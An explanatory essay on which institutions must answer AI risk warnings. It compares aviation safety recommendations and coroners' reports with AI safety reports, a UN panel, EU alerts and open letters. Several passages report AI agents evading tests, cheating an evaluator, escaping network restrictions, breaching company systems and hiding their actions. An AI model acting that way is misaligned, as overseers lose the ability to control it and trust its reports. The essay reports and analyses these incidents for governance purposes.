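# AI risk warnings that no institution must act on

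## What it means for a warning to have an owner

Warnings about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) come in four main kinds. Governments commission scientific reports that summarize what researchers know about the dangers. Scientists, executives and employees of AI companies sign open letters, make public statements and sometimes resign in protest. Developers (companies that train advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) publish the results of tests on their own products, and government testers publish findings too. When something has gone wrong, someone may file an incident report.

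Most of these warnings concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Laws often define them by the amount of computation used to train them. Many frontier models now work as agents that use websites, run code and take other actions with little supervision. With each new model, a developer usually publishes a system card, which reports the model's abilities, test results and safeguards. Many developers also have a safety framework, a published policy on which test results should trigger which precautions. Some incident reports describe a near miss, an event that caused no reportable harm but easily could have.

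A warning is a public or official message, backed by some evidence, that a serious harm may come. Its owner is an institution with a duty to assess it and then either act on it or explain why not. People warned of trouble before the 2008 financial crisis and before COVID-19, and capable institutions existed in both cases. That does not establish whether any of those institutions had to respond to the warnings, and the same is true for AI.

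### Power, duty and capacity

People who argue over who should have acted on a warning often run three things together.

An institution has the *power* to act on a warning if the law, or its control over the subject of the warning, lets it change the situation. It has a *duty* to act if doing nothing would breach an obligation. It has the *capacity* to act if it has the staff, money, information and technical skill to do so in time to be useful.

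Any one of these can exist without the others. In 2026 a bill in the US House of Representatives proposed to authorise the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, to revise how it grades control towers. The grade helps determine what air traffic controllers earn. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, said the FAA already had "the authority to do all of this now" and objected that the bill did not require the revision.

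The confusion matters because each gap needs a different remedy. Legislators can give a regulator a power or a duty with a single vote, but they cannot supply engineers who understand the problem that way. An agency with plenty of engineers may still leave a warning unanswered for years if nobody can require it to respond.

### Six questions to ask of any warning

The following test separates these things. It applies equally well to a letter, a laboratory result or an accident report.

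1. Does the warning have a definite addressee?
2. Must the addressee record it?
3. Must the addressee assess it?
4. Must the addressee act or give reasons for not acting, and by when?
5. Does the addressee have the power to act?
6. Does anyone check that the addressee did what it had to do?

A warning has an owner when an institution has both a *duty to review* it and a *duty to respond* to it. The duty to review requires the institution only to read and assess the warning. The duty to respond requires it to act or give reasons for not acting, usually by a deadline. An owner may therefore refuse to act if it explains why. It may also lack the power to fix the problem, in which case the useful answer is that someone else must fix it.

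A duty can lapse unnoticed if no one checks that the owner is carrying it out, though such checking is not part of the definition of an owner. An FAA order required yearly reviews of helicopter route charts. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, D.C., killing 67 people. Afterward, the FAA could not produce evidence that it had carried out the reviews, according to the trade publication The Air Current. The helicopter's route passed within 75 vertical feet of the airliner's path, and the NTSB thought the reviews should have caught this conflict.

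### Safety recommendations in American transport

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends ways to prevent the next one. It cannot order anyone to carry them out, as its *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* explains. But section 1135 of title 49 of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation to give the board a formal written response to each recommendation within 90 days of receiving it. The response must state whether the Secretary intends to adopt the recommendation in full, in part, or not at all, with a timetable for any part to be adopted and detailed reasons for any part refused. The board puts the recommendation and the response in a free public database.

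A July order from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) sets out how its agencies must handle NTSB recommendations. Agency heads, including the FAA's, have the same 90 days to respond to recommendations sent directly to them, and 30 days for those the NTSB marks as urgent. The initial response must address the merits of the recommendation. A policy office under the Secretary keeps a record of every open recommendation, and each agency must tell that office about serious disagreements with the NTSB, including disputes over cost.

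A recommendation to the FAA has an addressee, a record, an assessment and a deadline, and the FAA can write binding rules for airlines. Checks on the FAA's response are weaker. The NTSB grades each reply, most often as open or closed and as acceptable or unacceptable. The Secretary of Transportation also sends Congress a yearly report on unfinished and refused recommendations about airline operations, though in 2024 Congress repealed a separate requirement for yearly regulatory status reports. Section 1135 sets no penalty for a late, vague or missing response. If no response arrives, the recommendation keeps the label "Open—Await Response".

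The long dispute over cockpit traffic displays shows what a refusal can look like. Aircraft in much of the busiest US airspace must broadcast their position through ADS-B Out. A companion technology, ADS-B In, lets pilots receive those broadcasts and see nearby aircraft on a screen. Since 2008, the NTSB has pressed the FAA to require ADS-B In, including in April 2021, after two air-tour planes had collided in Alaska. The NTSB's *Limitations of See-and-Avoid, Lack of Warning Alerts, Led to Alaska Midair Collision* announced recommendations for collision alerts on air tours in busy areas and on all flights under Part 135, the rules for commuter and on-demand operators.

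The Air Current traced the FAA's replies through the public correspondence. The FAA first agreed that such systems "contribute to aviation safety", but it preferred voluntary adoption because a rule could take several years. In 2022 the board told the FAA that this was not enough. The FAA took almost a year and a half to answer that its existing requirements were adequate and that it would add no others "at this time". It repeated this position in 2024.

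By then the FAA had answered and given a reason, and the law required little else. The 90-day limit in section 1135 applies only to the first response to a recommendation, which is why a later reply could take a year and a half.

Neither aircraft in the 2025 collision had a full ADS-B In installation. In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB listed the FAA's failure to carry out the board's earlier recommendations, including the one on ADS-B In. The 2021 recommendation covered commuter and on-demand operators, but the collision involved a scheduled airliner and a military helicopter, so adopting it would not by itself have put a display in either cockpit. The broader requirement the board had sought since 2008 might have done so.

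The board's final report, in January 2026, contained 50 new recommendations, nearly three dozen of them to the FAA. The FAA's responses appeared on the last day of the 90-day window. The agency promised to "initiate rulemaking" on ADS-B In and added that legislation might dictate the timing. On many other points it said it was "reviewing" or "evaluating". A reader would struggle to sort these responses into acceptances and refusals. Six months after its report, the NTSB complained that the country was "no closer" to closing many of the safety gaps. In November Congress agreed to require traffic-locating systems in civilian aircraft (Associated Press, *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*, 2026), but by early December the measure was not yet law.

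The department's July 2026 order may make refusals even harder to spot. The statute lets the Secretary "refuse" a recommendation, but the corresponding option in the order is to "identify barriers that prevent adopting the recommendation" and explain them, which an agency can do without explicitly refusing.

Outright failure is nonetheless the less common outcome. For 2025, NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* lists 67 recommendations closed as acceptable and 9 closed as unacceptable. Those totals exclude recommendations that are still open, as they are for most of a slow dispute. But InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* examined 25 years of recommendations to the FAA and found that nearly a quarter had ended in unacceptable action or been replaced by a new recommendation after another crash.

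### Coroners' reports in England and Wales

Coroners investigate deaths that may be violent or unnatural, or whose cause is unknown. Sometimes an investigation reveals a danger to other people, such as a prison that misses signs of suicide risk or a hospital that loses test results. If the coroner believes that action should be taken, the coroner must send a report to a person or organisation that may have the power to take it. These reports were optional until the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 made them a duty, as the Chief Coroner's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths* (2026) explains. Coroners issued 550 reports in 2023, up from 418 in 2022 (Prager and Smith, *Prevention of Future Death Reports*, 2025).

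The recipient of a coroner's report to prevent future deaths has 56 days to reply, unless the coroner allows longer. Under Regulation 29, in the part of the coroners' regulations headed *Action to prevent other deaths*, the reply must either give details of action that somebody has taken or will take, with a timetable, or explain why the recipient proposes no action. The standard form for these reports, the Chief Coroner's *Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2026), has a space for the date the reply is due.

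Here too there is a definite addressee and a deadline. The recipient has no separate legal duty to log or study the report, although it is hard to write either kind of reply without doing so. The coroner sends a copy to the Chief Coroner, who publishes most reports and replies, so a record exists whatever the recipient does. Under the guidance, coroners choosing an addressee should look for someone senior enough to act, and they may consider whether that person has any realistic prospect of acting, "including on resource grounds".

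Unlike the NTSB, a coroner may not recommend a remedy. The coroner's report identifies the concern and leaves the solution to the recipient. This makes evasion easier, because the recipient has no specific measure to refuse and can reply with a list of activities that do little to address the problem.

A reasoned refusal satisfies the law. The Chief Coroner's guidance recommends one to recipients who think a report rests on a mistake, because nobody can withdraw a report once the coroner has sent it. Silence breaches the law but has few consequences. Under the Chief Coroner's *Chapter 16*, a coroner who chases a missing reply, or asks for more detail about a vague one, exceeds their powers. The coroner can write to the bereaved family to explain, in neutral terms, that the recipient is in breach, and may send the recipient a copy in the hope of prompting a late reply.

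The remaining sanction for not replying is embarrassment. Twice a year the Chief Coroner, Alexia Durran, publishes *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports*, a list of recipients who have not replied, which she has called a "badge of dishonour". On 21 May 2024, a coroner in Cheshire sent the Ministry of Justice a report about the death of Christine McDonald. The reply was due on 16 July, but the case was still listed when the office added its June 2026 figures. The ministry appears in seven of the 25 entries for 2024. Private companies also appear, including the question-and-answer website Quora.

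The lists have shrunk from 25 entries for 2024 to 12 for the following six months, then nine, then three. Publicity may be working, but the lists are a poor measure of punctuality because the office removes an entry once a reply arrives, according to the Chief Coroner's *Prevention of Future Deaths Report Publication Process Flowchart* (2026). A recipient who replies four months late can therefore be missing from the lists.

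### An open letter under the same test

When a coroner sends the Ministry of Justice a report about a danger in a prison, the ministry must reply within 56 days. If a group of former prison officers warn of the same danger in an open letter in a national newspaper, the ministry doesn't have to do anything, even though the evidence may be identical and the officers may well know more than the coroner.

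The letter does badly on most of the six questions. It may name a minister, but it may equally address "the government", an industry or the public at large. No official has to file it or consider whether it is right. There is no deadline after which silence counts as a failure, and nobody has the job of checking for a reply. The letter has a fair chance only on the question of power, since its readers may include people who could fix the problem immediately.

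The letter can still be useful, because ministers answer letters when enough voters care about them. A warning with an owner can also go unheeded for many years, as the FAA's record on ADS-B In shows. But the FAA had to put its refusal in writing, with a reason, where investigators could find it after the collision, whereas a minister can ignore an open letter without leaving any such document.

Four public bodies come up repeatedly when an AI warning needs somewhere to go:

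- The **AI Office** is the European Commission body that enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act.
- **Cal OES**, the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, receives the incident reports that developers must file under a state law called SB 53.
- **UK AISI**, the UK AI Security Institute, is a government body that tests AI models; it has no regulatory powers, so it can find a danger but cannot order a developer to remove it.
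- The **Super Intelligence Force** is a White House task force from October 2026, a four-member team under Jay Clayton with the job of coordinating federal work on AI, according to ANI's *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026).

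## Scientific reports commissioned by governments

Governments commissioned the main international reports on AI risk and nominated many of the experts who advise on them. Nobody has to answer an open letter, since nobody commissioned it, but one might expect a government to have to answer a report it commissioned.

### Making the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a mandate from political leaders at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. They wanted a shared base of evidence for decisions about general-purpose AI. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, chairs the report.

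More than 100 experts contribute, though a smaller team of over 30 does the writing. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to senior researchers, to reviewers from civil society and industry (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), and to an Expert Advisory Panel whose members represent more than 30 countries and international organisations. The published list of nominating bodies includes China, India, the EU and the UN, but not the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

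The nominees have no veto. They give "technical feedback only", and the writers decide which comments to use. Staff from UK AISI and from Mila, a research institute in Quebec, run the secretariat, and the British Crown owns the copyright, but no government has to approve the text. A disclaimer states that the text should not be taken as the view of any government that supported the work.

Despite this freedom, the report makes no specific policy recommendations. It sets out the evidence and leaves the choice to policymakers. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

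### What the February 2026 edition found

Developers test a model before release partly to learn whether it is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the test. A dangerous ability could therefore go undetected until after the model's release.

An example of agents exploiting loopholes followed within months. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got past network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reports that no human directed the individual steps. The February warning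 was mainly about tests that miss a danger, but in this case the tests themselves let the agents do damage.

The evidence on cyberattacks came from AI companies' own security analyses, which indicated that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI tools in real operations. This evidence may miss a lot, because a company mostly sees what people do with its own products. It also described people using AI as a tool, whereas the summer's breach had no human attacker.

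Bengio and colleagues noted that several companies had released models in 2025 with additional safeguards, after pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop a biological weapon. The tests did not show that the models would provide such help, but the companies considered the possibility serious enough to spend effort on.

The February edition also reported that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Agents can now complete much longer tasks. Twelve companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. When the edition was published, most efforts to manage the risks were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to write some of them into law.

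### What governments did with it

Two ministers wrote forewords to the report. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, called it "an essential tool for policymakers and world leaders" and looked forward to its appearance at the AI Impact Summit in India later that month. Ashwini Vaishnaw, an Indian minister, wrote that the world's frameworks for managing AI risk were "still immature" and had significant gaps in evidence, which "must be addressed alongside innovation". This amounts to accepting one of the report's findings, but he did not say who should close the gaps or by when.

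A foreword is printed with the report, so it cannot be a considered response to it. It is unclear whether the summit, a government or a parliament later responded formally, and none of them had to. The mandate from Bletchley was to produce evidence that would inform decisions, and the procedure ends at publication. Governments are not required to state which findings they accept, so there is no deadline after which their silence counts as a failure. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a ministry studied the report closely and changed its plans or never opened it.

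At the India summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced the appointment of 40 experts to a UN scientific panel on AI, according to UN India.

### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting where governments discuss the subject. The resolution passed without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Assembly asked the panel for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, plus thematic briefs as the panel sees fit.

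Most of the duties in this arrangement fall on the scientists. The panel presents its yearly report to the dialogue and gives updates up to twice a year so that it can hear views on its work, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. Governments have no legal duty to tell the panel how they will respond to its findings, because General Assembly resolutions on such subjects do not bind member states.

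The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July. Its central warning, which appears on the page introducing the report, was that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel also restated the evidence dilemma more sharply, warning that governments that wait for clear evidence may get it only after the chance to act has passed. Bengio, who co-chairs this panel too, said that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. The other co-chair, Maria Ressa, warned that on the present course humanity would not get the gains AI promises. Both statements appear in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

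At the launch, Guterres told governments not to wait and said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). A government that has received the evidence can no longer use ignorance as an excuse, but it still does not have to act on it.

The first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva five days later and lasted two days. Guterres told it that the world was running an experiment on its own societies "without a plan and without consent", according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. GDN Online reported that the meeting was not intended to produce a treaty. Delegates were there to discuss how to set rules, and countries could attend without taking a position on any of the panel's findings. The next dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, and a new annual report will inform it.

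The panel issued its next warning before 2027, in a September brief on the OpenAI and Hugging Face breach. The brief drew on disclosures by both companies and an investigation by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. The panel concluded that stopping the agents this time did not show that people could keep control of more capable ones. It did not estimate how likely or how near a severe loss of control might be. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), stated the most serious concern, which was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

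The panel also observed that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. This seems to support creating a shared body to collect reports, but the panel, in keeping with its remit, did not recommend one. It reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle such problems and presented their methods as options for decision-makers.

Bengio, the panel's co-chair, was less restrained when speaking for himself. Two days after the brief, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he had told the Security Council that frontier AI should be licensed. The panel's reports do not mention that he considers licensing necessary.

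### The Secretary-General's call for a framework

On 23 November 2026, at the close of a Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados, Guterres asked UN member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses so countries could learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

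The next day he took the same message to the Security Council. He said that the panel gave all countries the same evidence, that the dialogue gave each of them a voice, and that "we must use them to build effective cooperation". Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) also reports his argument that the companies building AI systems must answer for them, as the makers of aircraft and medicines do.

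The Secretary-General used the scientists' findings to call for a framework by November 2027. He set that deadline himself, and he cannot write rules for AI or order states to negotiate them. If the date passes without a framework, no government will have broken an obligation by ignoring his call. In early December 2026 the call was less than two weeks old, too recent to conclude much from how states had received it. The New York dialogue, about halfway through the year he allowed, is the obvious place to see whether they have taken it up.

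The Barbados summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action, which urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also asked for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley.

### The EU's qualified alert

The EU's AI Act established a scientific panel, separate from the UN's, that can send a "qualified alert" to a regulator, the AI Office. Under Article 90, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the panel may send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, or if it suspects that a model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The law presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of models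 with systemic risk have further obligations, including risk assessment and incident reporting, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

The procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). It works as follows:

1. At least a simple majority of the panel's members must vote for the alert. It has to give reasons, describe the facts and identify a contact at the developer.
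2. The panel sends it to the AI Office through a secure interface.
3. The AI Office must evaluate the alert and decide whether to launch any measures, such as requesting information from the developer or evaluating the model itself.
4. It has two weeks to do this, counted from the day the alert is complete. If the office asks for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the information arrives.
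5. If the office decides against any measures, it closes the alert.

The AI Office must therefore decide, but it does not have to act, because Article 90 states only that the Commission "may exercise" its powers after an alert.

The regulation also doesn't say that the AI Office must give reasons when it closes an alert. The omission is odd, because the regulation requires reasons elsewhere. If the panel asks the office to obtain documents from a developer and the office refuses, it must tell the panel why. It must also give reasons to a national authority when it turns down that authority's request for the panel's help. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the administration to give reasons for its decisions, but whether that covers closing an alert is an open question. Under the regulation itself, the office must review an alert by a deadline but has no duty to respond to it.

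The panel was also late. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that in July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on qualified alerts to monitor general-purpose models from that August until its full enforcement powers began a year later. But the Commission did not appoint the panel's members until 1 June 2026, so for ten of those twelve months there was nobody to send an alert.

No qualified alert has become public so far. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, an account of a session on 23 November 2026, does not mention one. This does not quite prove that the panel has sent none, because the regulation does not expressly include alerts in what the secretariat must publish, as it does the experts' declarations of interest and the panel's opinions.

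The panel has also helped the AI Office question developers. Its 60 members, who again include Bengio, met specially on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the European Commission. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that members have since supplied questions for the office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which the EU is investigating. The office asked the companies about every instance in which a model had broken containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result. The scientists' concerns reached a regulator that was already asking questions, and a formal alert seems not to have been needed.

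An alert would be of little use for most of what the two international reports contain, because the panel must tie a "concrete identifiable risk" to a model and identify the developer responsible. The finding that safeguards are falling behind capabilities is about the whole industry. Bengio could sign that finding in one role and, as a member of the EU panel, have no particular model to name in an alert.

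### The six questions applied

The table applies the test for ownership to each kind of warning.

| Question | International AI Safety Report | UN panel's reports | Secretary-General's call | EU qualified alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definite addressee? | No, policymakers in general | In part: the Global Dialogue receives the annual report | Yes, UN member states | Yes, the AI Office |
| Duty to record it? | No | The dialogue receives it; no duty on each state | No | In effect, through the secure interface |
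| Duty to assess it? | No | No duty on any state | No | Yes |
| Duty to act or give reasons, and by when? | No | No | No; the one-year deadline is a request | Must decide within two weeks of a complete alert; no express duty to give reasons for closing it |
| Power to act? | Many governments that read it have some | Member states do; the dialogue does not | Yes, if states agree among themselves | Yes, in full since August 2026 |
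| Does anyone check? | No | No formal check on states | No formal check | In part: the office must inform the board of member states before launching measures, but the regulation is silent on closed alerts |

### Keeping science apart from recommendations

Scientists have good reasons to stop short of telling governments what to do. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientists need freedom from political influence for their assessments to be credible, but governments need those assessments to take account of political realities. He says that striking this delicate balance has helped bring about collective action on climate change and biodiversity, and warns that institutions decline when they lose it.

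If the UN panel had put Bengio's licensing proposal in the September brief, governments that oppose licensing would have had a motive to dispute the account of the breach as well. The part of the panel's work on which nearly everyone could agree might then have become contested. Expertise in machine learning also does not settle whether to license developers, because that decision depends partly on costs, competition and national security.

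However, neutrality can obscure who is responsible. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, complains that the panel's July report defines AI in a way that leaves out the people who develop and train it. Salvaggio thinks this definition undermines a sensible line in the same report, which attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. The wording matters in practice because if a report describes a danger without mentioning anyone whose decisions produced it, readers will have trouble working out who should act.

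The evidence dilemma is a harder problem for the neutral approach. Both sets of scientists say that waiting for clear evidence may mean waiting too long. Someone then has to judge how much evidence is enough. That is a political judgment, which the scientists have rightly declined to make, and no other body has the job of making it. Each report can therefore add to the evidence without obliging a government to say whether there is enough.

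Much of this would remain true even if the reports were full of recommendations, because a recommendation addressed to no one is just as easy to leave unanswered. Conversely, coroners in England and Wales may not prescribe a remedy, but the people they write to must still reply. Keeping science separate from policy is a reason for scientists not to recommend policies, but it doesn't explain why governments need not respond.

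This is probably because states are difficult to bind. A coroner can rely on an Act of Parliament, but no parliament has authority over the UN's 193 members. They accepted the panel without a vote, perhaps partly because it required so little of them. A national legislature could still act alone and require its ministers to say which findings they accept. But a government under that duty might press for findings that are easier to answer. The *International AI Safety Report* has some protection against this because its writers can reject a government's comments.

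## Open letters, public statements and resignations

Unlike the scientists who write official reports, people who sign open letters can demand anything of anyone.

### The 2023 letters and what followed

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Elon Musk signed it. Developers kept training such systems, as *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* recounts, and current systems are far more powerful than GPT-4.

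In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. It contained no specific request to anyone, which probably made it easier for rivals to sign.

A year later 25 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, made much more specific demands in the journal *Science*. According to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, they wanted well-funded expert regulators, mandatory risk assessments, governments prepared to license developers, and policies that "automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones". Under such policies, ministers would decide in advance how to respond, so nobody would need to persuade them at the critical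 moment.

### Red lines by the end of 2026

In September 2025, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, Maria Ressa, the journalist who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, and over 70 organisations signed it. The signatories asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement, on what AI must never do or be used to do, but left governments to decide what to prohibit.

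The call had a specific addressee and a date that the signers had set themselves. Two days later Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI by international bodies. He was not responding to the call, but his remarks left little doubt that he would have rejected it.

In late November 2026, with five weeks to go, Guterres was still asking states to start work on a framework.

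### A ban on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published a statement in October 2025 on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. Its signers called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Prince Harry and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and the number of signers eventually passed 100,000. In the organisers' own polling, 64% of respondents agreed with the position and 5% favoured the status quo.

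The organisers kept the text short to attract a wide range of people, but this meant it did not say which government or other body would impose the ban, or who would judge when scientists had reached a consensus. Almost a year later, several proposals were circulating in the US Congress, including some to ban superintelligent AI, but *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) found no firm plans there to regulate.

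### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development.

The signers had asked for the means to slow down later if necessary, but some news reports turned this into a demand to slow down. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, described the letter as "calling for the slowdown of the technology's development". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

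Their argument started from the leading companies' belief that they may be close to automating AI research. AI systems could then help design their successors, and capabilities might improve faster than people could understand or control them. Society might need to slow development to gain time. But each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has a reliable way to slow everyone at once or verify that they have slowed. A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

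The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list that a GitHub user saved on launch day, has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. A week later, more than 1,300 people had signed.

The companies responded quickly and favorably. Anthropic said it supported the letter. OpenAI said the world would probably need to pace AI at some point and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the "need" to slow development with White House officials. Because management at these two companies largely agreed with the letter, it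 was not much of a staff revolt.

Semafor reported that Trump had raised the possibility of further controls on AI. Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter outright and called for mandatory rules in a statement from his office, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

### Passing the request around

In early September a group of state legislators, including Scott Wiener of California and Alex Bores of New York, published their own call for the companies to "immediately" set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing development. The New York State Assembly (2026) document describes them as the lead lawmakers behind the country's three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety. The employees had asked the government to help because their companies could not slow down alone. The legislators can write binding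 rules for companies, but they asked the companies to coordinate among themselves.

In a long essay on 12 September, Amodei warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He wanted developers to accept outside scrutiny and slow down together. He argued that voluntary action by one company would not be enough, and that democratic governments should therefore coordinate safety standards and negotiate with countries such as China. Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported him.

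Trump called it "a hoax" and said the United States had to stay ahead of China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, told the companies to slow down on their own if their unreleased models scared them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

A fortnight later Trump changed his approach, though not necessarily his view. On 29 September he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that each company promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess them, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that on 4 October he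 announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission.

The statements may have contributed to this, but so may the summer's security breaches and the approaching midterm elections. The employees had requested a way for governments to slow several companies in several countries at once, whereas the accord provided for auditors, who can tell a board whether its company's controls work.

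### "Not a safe AI company"

More Anthropic employees signed the July letter than employees of any other company. In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement whose signers called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally.

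The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that Max Tegmark, Judea Pearl and Steven Pinker signed the statement. Some accelerationists, who generally want AI to advance faster, also signed. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

These signers, unlike those behind the earlier statements, were judging a single company, Anthropic. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, so prospective investors were a possible audience with some power over it. Amodei's September essay gives the company's general defence, that one developer slowing down by itself would not solve the problem. The dispute is partly over whether that excuses continuing to race.

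### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81* (2026). Public attention to the risk surged. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at above 10%, while judging current models to be low-risk. Hubinger's view hardly contradicts Coxon's on the size of the danger, but it does not settle whether Anthropic was acting responsibly.

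By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026). Outsiders mostly can't compare what OpenAI publishes with how it works, as Robinson could, so they have little basis for choosing between his account and the company's.

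Resigning is a greater sacrifice than signing a letter, so it is better evidence that the person means it. On 8 October Bengio urged staff who put safety first to leave the frontier developers, but people who follow his advice lose access to new evidence and to the reporting channels that the law reserves for employees.

### Critics and signers

Sacks also complained that Amodei's essay smacked of "regulatory capture", the use of rules to protect established companies from newer rivals. In August he had already accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the American vehicle-licensing offices known for their queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, answered that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Trump objected on nearly opposite grounds, arguing that strong regulation would bankrupt the companies, so their leaders could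 not really want it.

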